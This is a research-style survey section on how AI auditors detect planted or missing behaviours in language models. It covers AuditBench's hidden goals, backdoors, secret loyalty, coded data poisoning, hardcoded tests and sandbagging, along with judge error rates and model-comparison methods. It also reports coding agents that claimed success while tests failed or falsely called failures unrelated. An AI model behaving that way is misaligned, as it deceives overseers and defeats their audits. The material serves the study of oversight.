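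### Success rates with planted behaviors

In 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents with different jobs.

| Agent | Its task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Uncover a hidden goal that the target was trained to keep secret | 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behavior that researchers describe to it | 88% of runs told models with the behavior from models without it |
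| Red-teaming agent | Hold many conversations and look for anything concerning | 7 of 10 planted behaviors |

Pooling helped because the investigator tended to fixate on its first ideas. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams had solved the same puzzle. Anthropic also used the puzzle while developing the agent, so the success rate may be higher than it would be on a new puzzle.

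The evaluation agent's task was easier in one respect because someone had already named the behavior. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviors. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* mentions self-promotion, hardcoded answers to software tests, and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly). Only sandbagging mainly involves withholding something, and one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

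AuditBench is larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in four models. They trained half the models on conversations that showed the behavior and half on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to it. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the automated auditor found the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model writes many text fragments, and the target continues them outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. The success rate across all tools averaged 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

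These are detection rates without a false-alarm rate. Every target had a planted behavior, the agent had this information, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. An agent that always included flattery in its list of guesses would be right about four of the 56 models without asking any questions.

Some audits include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing.

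An audit can also miss a planted behavior because the target model seldom shows it, rather than because the auditor is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for this problem. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger models based on Llama 3.3 70B, for which the share may be different.

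### What the 14 planted behaviors add and withhold

Sheshadri and colleagues did not sort their behaviors into additions and omissions. The table does so on the basis of their short descriptions.

| Planted behavior | What the model adds | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praise for the user | – |
| Emotional bond | Attempts to make the user attached to it | – |
| Self-promotion | Summaries slanted in its own favor | – |
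| Increasing pep | More enthusiasm as the conversation goes on | – |
| Defending objects | Defense of the dignity of inanimate objects | – |
| Secret loyalty | A slant toward Russia's interests | – |
| Opposition to AI regulation | Skepticism about specific laws | – |
| Invented citations | False sources on AI safety | – |
| Data poisoning | Coded messages about AI welfare in synthetic data | – |
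| Reward wireheading | Loopholes that let an AI earn reward without doing its task | – |
| Animal welfare | Concern for animals | Information that could help someone harm them |
| Contextual optimism | Praise for Anthropic researchers | Criticism of their work |
| Deference to users | Agreement with mistakes | Corrections |
| Hardcoded test cases | Code that only passes the tests | The admission that the problem is impossible |

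Ten of the behaviors only add something, four both add and withhold something, and none only withholds. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a model that invents a citation also fails to admit that it has no source, and a slant toward Russia may work partly by leaving facts out.

Sheshadri and colleagues plot success rates for each model and give exact counts in the text for a few behaviors. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in 17 of 64, although both behaviors involve withholding something. Success varied just as much among behaviors that involve adding something. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, but on one type of model it found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs.

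Comparing averages for the two groups would not help much either, because one group has ten behaviors and the other has four, and the behaviors differ in how often they appear. Flattery appears in almost any conversation, while contextual optimism appears only when the user works at Anthropic. AuditBench results therefore don't show whether auditors miss absences more often than additions.

Sheshadri and colleagues show where audits go wrong, and both of the main problems would also affect audits for missing behaviors. The first is that the right situation never comes up, so the agent can't observe the behavior and identify it. With chat alone, the agent rarely found contextual optimism. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models when it could have the target write the user's side of a conversation, because the target then invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed this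 up by posing as different users and asking the same questions.

The second problem is forming the right hypothesis, which is harder than checking it, as with the answer keys. On the models that hardcode test cases, a tool that reads the target's internal activity pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Filtering can also hide omissions from the agent. One tool, Petri, holds test conversations with a target. It produced about 318 conversations per model, but the agent received only the 50 that a judge had scored as most concerning or bizarre. A helpful reply that merely lacks a warning would probably score low on both counts. Petri's ready-made scenarios also mostly involve chances for sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent did better on deference to users (41 of 64 runs) but worse on animal welfare (37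 of 64).

### Comparing two models

An auditor with two models can use one as the standard for the other, which makes the audit a kind of odd-one-out judgment. If only one model gives a warning, the auditor can see it in that model's reply.

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, turned this into a game between two teams of people. One team made pairs of models in which one model had an undesirable property, and the other team had to identify that model and the property. In two rounds, the first team trained a small language model to show a new behaviour, either offering false cures for incurable diseases or promoting the detergent Tide. In another round, it tried to remove a larger model's knowledge of Harry Potter.

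The auditors discovered the Tide promotion with a few hints. In the medical round, they noticed that one model's stories about cancer patients had happier endings, but did not work out what it had learned to do. They found the missing Harry Potter knowledge only with very strong hints. Standard benchmarks and asking the models about themselves revealed nothing, so the auditors succeeded only by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to book titles.

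This is weak evidence that additions are easier to find, because there was only one removal and two additions, and the models, hints and methods all differed. A missing property is also easy to find when the auditor happens to run a test that requires it. In an earlier round with image classifiers, the undesirable model had not been trained to withstand images altered to fool it, and the auditors picked it out every time by showing both models such images.

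In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison of two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model describes the differences between each pair of replies, and a program groups similar descriptions. The other method compares the features that the replies activate inside a third model. Both methods produce statements of the form "Model A does X more". This form also covers losses, since "A gives fewer warnings" can be restated as "B gives more warnings".

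Kempf and colleagues then checked each statement on 500 new prompts. A statement's frequency is the share of prompts on which the two replies differ in the described behavior, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it points to the right model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. A statement that a model drops a warning only with certain drugs would also have a low frequency, and the difference might never appear in a few hundred everyday prompts.

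The description-based method also detected that this model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which is a loss. But neither method was tested separately on planted losses and planted gains. The two measures also apply only to differences a method reports, so they can't show what it missed.

Google DeepMind used an agent that writes its own prompts to compare two models. The agent has ten turns, can request up to five replies to each prompt from both models, and starts by assuming the models are identical. In one test, the researchers planted small style changes in a model, such as different indentation in its code. The agent almost always did better than a similar agent with access to only one model. When the indentation changed only in response to prompts that mentioned an animal, the two-model agent reported the indentation, while the one-model agent reported that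 nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. That may well be true, but without a second model the agent could not tell that it was normal.

One of the planted changes made a model omit LaTeX, a notation for formulas, where it would normally appear and add it where it normally wouldn't. This is close to a matched test of loss and gain, but the published scores combine the two directions.

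The agent also found unintended losses of behavior. One model had been trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agent missed this assumption but noticed that, in safety-critical conversations, the model had stopped saying that it was an AI and that it could not give medical advice. Kempf and colleagues tested the same model and also missed the assumption, finding shorter, poorer replies instead. They attribute this to the prompts, few of which gave the model a reason to reveal what it assumed about the user.

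A comparison of two released models found something similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a crisis helpline when it refused a request for help with violence, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Google DeepMind presents this as an improvement that removes needless helpline messages. It also shows that an agent comparing models can notice when a cautionary sentence disappears. These are individual findings that the researchers spot-checked, so they don't give a detection rate.

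### Comparing one model with seven others

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closest to the classic odd-one-out task. They put the same questions to eight models and tested, for each model in turn, whether its replies differed from those of the other seven. They wanted to find policies that one company builds into its model, such as avoiding certain political topics.

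Their first measure turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model's deviation on a question is the average distance between its reply and the other replies:

deviation of model j = (1/7) × sum of the distances from reply j to the other seven replies

On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, the version of DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's website had an average deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.023 among the other seven. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out.

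This measure is not inherently biased toward presence, because the distance between a reply with a warning and one without is the same in both directions. The other replies in the set can still create an asymmetry, as Rosenholtz argued for uneven displays. Suppose that distance is 0.02. If seven identical replies lack the warning, they are 0 apart, and the one reply with a warning stands out by the full 0.02. If seven replies have differently worded warnings that are 0.01 apart, that variation is subtracted, and the one reply without a warning stands out by only 0.01.

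The distance also doesn't show what kind of difference it has detected. On questions about American politics, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, apparently because of their style.

The second measure is an LLM judge that scores each reply from 1, for a neutral answer, to 10, for complete censorship or refusal. It flagged DeepSeek's own version on the Chinese topics and no model on the American ones. However, the judge reads one reply at a time, and only the scores are compared. If a reply omits an awkward fact without any sign of evasion, the judge can detect the omission only from its own knowledge, not by comparing the reply with the other seven.

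The judge's test is also one-sided, since it flags a model only for being more evasive than its peers. A model that had lost its refusals could score lower than the others and pass. In their one controlled experiment, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small model on DeepSeek's evasive answers, and both measures rose with the share of those answers in the training data. They did not run the reverse experiment, so their results don't compare losses of evasiveness with gains.

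### When a missing behavior leaves text behind

When two models are compared, whether a difference is an absence or a presence is largely a matter of description, since whatever one model has lost, the other has more of. For example, a model that no longer refuses to explain how to make a weapon is also a model that explains how to make one.

An auditor examining a single model has only the transcript, which stays the same however someone describes the behavior. The audit depends on whether the transcript contains a passage that a judge could identify as wrong.

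| What is missing | What the transcript contains instead | Is there a passage to point to? |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Dangerous instructions | Yes |
| A correction | Agreement with the user's mistake | Yes, if the judge knows it is a mistake |
| An admission of failure | A claim of success | Yes, if the judge can check the work |
| An answer on a censored topic | A refusal or evasive reply | Yes |
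| A warning | A correct but incomplete answer | No |
| A clarifying question | A fluent answer based on a guess | Usually not |
| A report of a problem | A finished task and no mention of the problem | No |

The first four rows are like Treisman and Souther's green letters, where removing the green leaves another color to look for. The last three rows are like the plain circle, which has no added feature to look for. The four AuditBench behaviors in which the model withholds something mostly belong in the first group, because the model also expresses concern for animals, praises the work, agrees with the mistake or provides fake code. AuditBench has no clear example of the second group.

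None of the studies described here tested auditors on matched pairs, in which the same behavior is added to one model and removed from another. Any ranking of missing behaviors by how hard they are to detect is therefore a prediction. The closest supporting evidence is that LLM judges of medical notes detected false statements far better than omissions.

The cases in the last three rows are likely to be the hardest to detect, especially when the rest of the reply is good and the situation rarely comes up. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a spreadsheet of payments, and the agent finds an invoice that was paid twice. It tidies the sheet correctly but doesn't mention the double payment. Its final message is true, and the sheet looks as it should. An auditor would notice the failure only if it had planted the double payment or read the sheet closely enough to find it.

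Missing warnings should be somewhat easier to notice when they have a standard form and belong in many conversations, like the AI disclaimer that Google DeepMind's agent noticed, though that agent also had the original model to compare with. Comparing models can reveal a missing behavior only if at least one of them has it. If no version of a model has ever asked a question before deleting a user's files, comparing versions won't reveal the omission, and the auditor must again rely on its own expectations.

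## Testing for missing behaviour in a safety audit

Most transcripts in an audit receive a clean verdict. An auditor who has estimated the judge's detection and false-alarm rates can work out how much evidence one verdict provides and how many clean trials are needed to support a claim about a model.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 of an agent's transcripts, and 10% of the agent's transcripts lack a required behavior. Suppose also that the judge does as well as the single enumerate-then-check prompt did on medical notes, with a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

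| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior missing (100) | 37 | 63 |
| Behavior present (900) | 56 | 844 |
| Share with the behavior missing | 40% | 7% |

After a flag, the probability that the behavior is missing rises from 10% to about 40%, which is a good reason to read the transcript. After a pass, it falls only to about 7%.

These rates may not hold for safety transcripts, and they are uncertain even for medical notes. The false-alarm rate comes from 112 sound notes, and Fox and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 3.1% to 12.3%. A flagged transcript would have a 57% probability of containing an omission if the rate were 3.1%, and a 25% probability if it were 12.3%. The probability for a transcript that passed would stay at about 7%, because it depends mainly on how many omissions the judge misses.

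In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured similar rates on coding agents. They tested whether models notice unfulfilled obligations, which are safety-critical acts an agent should have performed but didn't. In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a login page but didn't add a check to reject expired sessions, so an old cookie kept working. The test has 120 runs with at least one unfulfilled obligation and 120 runs of the same tasks with none.

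Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 93.3% of the runs with an unfulfilled obligation and 20.8% of the others. If 10% of transcripts were faulty, a flagged transcript would have a 33% chance of being faulty, and a passed one would have a 0.9% chance. The low figure for passed transcripts depends on a generous detection rate. Claude got credit for reporting any obligation, even the wrong one, and it identified only 49% of the actual obligations. The faulty runs also had 2.8 unfulfilled obligations on average, which gave Claude several chances to flag each run.

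At the other extreme, Llama Guard 3, a model built to screen for unsafe content, reported no obligations in any run, so a pass from it would leave the probability at 10%. Because judges differ so much, an auditor needs to measure the rates of its chosen judge on transcripts like the ones it plans to check.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an audit creates the right situation 300 times and finds no failures. If the model fails at rate p and the judge notices each failure with probability d, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

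p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d ≈ 3 / (n × d)

| Share of failures the judge sees | Upper bound after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 36.9% | 2.7% | about 810 |
| 24.6% | 4.0% | about 1,220 |
| 7.0% | 14% | about 4,280 |

The pipeline that checks medical notes fact by fact has a detection rate of 24.6%, while the single prompt's rate is 7.0% for facts that still appear elsewhere in the note. If the judge is bad at detecting the kind of behavior that is missing, its average detection rate makes the bound look much tighter than it is.

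The formula applies only if the trials are independent, and 300 rewordings of one prompt are not. It also requires that there be no confirmed failures, though some transcripts may be flagged. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 6.2% would flag about 19 of 300 sound transcripts, and someone would have to read each flagged transcript and correctly conclude that it contains no failure.

Only trials that call for the behavior count toward the bound on the failure rate. If an auditor collects 300 ordinary conversations and 30 of them call for the behavior, the bound is 9.5% with a perfect judge and about 26% with a judge that detects 36.9% of failures.

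### Turning a specification into closed checks

A behavior specification is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. Judging whether a transcript follows the whole document is an open-ended task. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) set a judge this task with a prompt that contains OpenAI's entire Model Spec and one reply to check for compliance.

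A closed check tests for one act in one situation. It must specify the triggering situation, the expected act and what counts as having done it. The following check is for the requirement that a coding agent report failed tests.

| Part of the check | Content |
|---|---|
| Triggering situation | The command log shows a test that failed the last time the agent ran it |
| Expected act | The agent tells the user about the failure in its final message |
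| Counts as done | The message names the test or describes what failed |
| Does not count | The agent mentions the failure only in its private notes, or says only that the work is "mostly complete" |

A program can find the failed test in the log. The judge then only has to decide whether the final message mentions that test and, if so, quote the relevant sentence. To create this situation, the auditor can plant a test that the agent has no legitimate way to pass. Some runs should have no failing test, to catch an agent that reports a failure every time.

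Studies of coding agents show why the definitions matter. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported the work as complete and named no problem in 52% of the steps that failed hidden tests. Agents typically stopped once the tests they could see had passed, so many may not have known of a failure, and the 52% is not a rate of concealment. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case, an agent had identified a defect, left it unfixed and reported that all tests passed. The evaluators counted the omission of the known defect against the agent, but not its silence about a hidden test that only they could see.

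Auditors also need a separate check for whether an agent's explanation of a failure is true. In *FeatureArc* (2026), 367 stages of work ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it. An agent that tells the user this passes the check above even if the explanation is false, because it has reported the failure.

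A failure that the agent later fixes is another borderline case. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent that temporarily undid its own changes to run a comparison. The command crashed before any tests ran, and the agent restored its changes and tried again successfully. Its reports gave the final result but left out the crash. The check in the table would not apply, because no test was failing at the end. To detect such risky moments, an auditor needs a check with a different trigger.

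Some of this checking needs no language model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs using counts and fixed lists of phrases. The comparison finds runs in which an agent claims tests pass without having run any, or runs a destructive command and never mentions it. In a related count, most of the 14 agent set-ups had no runs, out of 12, in which the agent both took a shortcut and reported the job as done. By the formula above, 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 22%, even if the script catches every failure.

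*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates writing the checks for long manuals. A language model reads part of a company manual, invents a situation and lists the software actions that an agent must or must not take, and in what order. For example, if a monitor is in stock, the agent must not create a purchase order for one. The model separately writes a formal description of the same rules, and a logic solver looks for sequences of actions that satisfy one version but violate the other. Mismatches go back for repair. This can catch a rule that the model left out of one version, but not a rule missing from both.

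Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) distinguishes clear rules from good judgment that a model applies in context. Clear rules are much easier to convert into closed checks, but an auditor can still write checks for cases where good judgment has an obvious result, such as asking before deleting the only copy of a file.

### How existing evaluations score required and prohibited acts

Evaluations built from developers' specifications generally combine required and prohibited acts in a single compliance score, so they don't show whether models omit required acts more often than they commit prohibited ones.

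*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) comes closest to using closed checks. OpenAI's test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of its Model Spec, and each prompt has its own short rubric. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The rubric accepts only a reply with exactly one haiku. To test the rubrics, researchers wrote replies, people labeled them compliant or noncompliant, and the researchers checked that the grader agreed with the labels.

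The grader scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe break the results down by section of the Model Spec, but not by whether a clause requires or prohibits something.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge model marked whether each reply adhered to the statement, but a single mark can mislead. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also avoid being prescriptive and give only generic advice. The judges marked replies as noncompliant because they explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Most models therefore scored low on preventing imminent harm, even when they had tried to prevent it. Separate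 checks for the attempt to help and for prescriptive advice would have shown which part of the statement the replies violated.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. The auditing agent Petri put models under pressure in long conversations, and a further step checked the flagged transcripts against the specification. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Checking flagged transcripts removes false alarms but can't recover unflagged violations. If every violation were a missing behaviour and the audit caught only 36.9% of them, the true rate for Sonnet 4.6 would be about 5.4%. The real correction is probably smaller, because many violations involve text that a judge can point to.

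Some required acts may have no published test at all. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, which discusses whether the model avoids destroying data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether it pauses for clarification or approval when it should.

Outside developers' specifications, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) score prohibitions separately in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, which tests 16 systems on customer-service and sales tasks in a simulated business. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected all of them in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of trials, the agent did nothing forbidden and still failed. Not all of these failures are omissions, since an agent can also take the right action with the wrong details. Still, respecting every prohibition is weak evidence that an agent does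 what it should, because an agent that did nothing would also respect them all.

Feng and colleagues found that omissions can also be the more common safety failure. They had a model classify why coding agents' programs failed security tests. Among GLM-5.3's programs that worked as intended, 56.9% failed to do something required and 30.0% did something forbidden. The split depends partly on how each failure is described, because leaving an expiry check out of a login page can also be described as writing an insecure login page.

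### A matched test of the auditor

None of these evaluations shows whether an auditor finds an added behavior more easily than a missing one. Feng and colleagues paired faulty runs with sound runs of the same task, but they produced the sound runs by repeating the task, so the runs in a pair can differ in many other ways. They also did not test forbidden actions in the same way.

A fair test would use one behavior in both directions. Suppose the behavior is asking for confirmation before deleting a file. Developers might require this in an office assistant and forbid it in an unattended overnight job, so neither asking nor skipping the request is wrong in itself. The experimenter makes two copies of each transcript, one with the request and one without, and uses the same sentence for the request everywhere.

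| What the auditor sees | Behavior added | Behavior removed | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight transcripts together | 1 agent asks, 7 don't | 7 agents ask, 1 doesn't | All ask, or none do |
| One transcript and a written rule | Agent asks, rule forbids it | Agent doesn't ask, rule requires it | Agent follows the rule |

The auditor gets the same question each time, which for the sets of eight could be "Does one agent behave differently from the others, and if so, how?" Each transcript should appear in both directions and in every position. The auditor should get credit only if it names both the right transcript and the right behavior.

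The clean controls give a false-alarm rate for each direction. A follow-up could require the auditor to choose one of the eight transcripts, which would remove the effect of any general reluctance to report a difference. For the single transcripts, the rule that forbids asking may need the word "not", which could itself make the task harder. The experimenter can check this by also trying a rule such as "work without interruption".

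Comparing the two rows would help show where the auditor has trouble. If removals are harder to find only in single transcripts, the auditor can notice a missing act when other transcripts show what is normal, but has trouble applying a written rule. If removals are harder to find in both rows, a missing act is difficult to notice even with examples for comparison.

The test would need about 150 independent sets in each direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 60% correct. It would need more if several sets were built from the same few transcripts, because those sets would not be independent.

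To test an auditor that questions models itself, researchers would train some copies of a model to ask permission before deleting anything and others not to ask, then check that each copy behaves as intended. They could run the audit once with the auditor choosing its own prompts and once with transcripts that already contain a deletion. If the auditor failed only when choosing its own prompts, that would mean it never created a situation that called for a deletion. If it failed both times, that would mean it also overlooks the missing request when a transcript shows the deletion.

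### What lists and comparisons miss

A checklist covers only what its writers thought of. *UserSWE* (2026) extends its checklist after each round of tests by having someone read transcripts and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day per round. This works for failures that the reader notices, but the review is open-ended, so quiet omissions are likely to be added last. The specification may have gaps too. Chan warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to leave out behaviors they expect their models to do badly on.

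Language models can draft the checks, but they also invent requirements. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that discards any model-written test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. For all but the weakest models, wrongful rejections fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, although only 5–39% of the suites passed the filter. An auditor could filter safety checks in the same way, using transcripts in which the agent is known to have acted correctly. This would remove checks that are too strict, but it wouldn't add missing ones.

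Long lists of checks also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly fails 1% of sound transcripts and the errors are independent, applying 225 checks to every transcript would flag about 90% of the sound ones. Applying only five would flag about 5%. This is a practical reason to specify the situation that triggers each check, so that each transcript gets only the relevant ones.

Fox and colleagues found the same problem in medical notes. A judge that used a checklist of about 25 items flagged 50.9% of sound notes. When their own pipeline flagged notes for less important missing facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but so did false alarms, from 2.7% to 35.7%. Auditors therefore have to decide which missing behaviors are serious enough to flag.

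An auditor can find a missing behavior by comparing models, without a list of behaviors to check for, but this fails when every model lacks the behavior. The auditor can then instruct a model to perform it and compare other transcripts with that one, but has to think of the behavior first.
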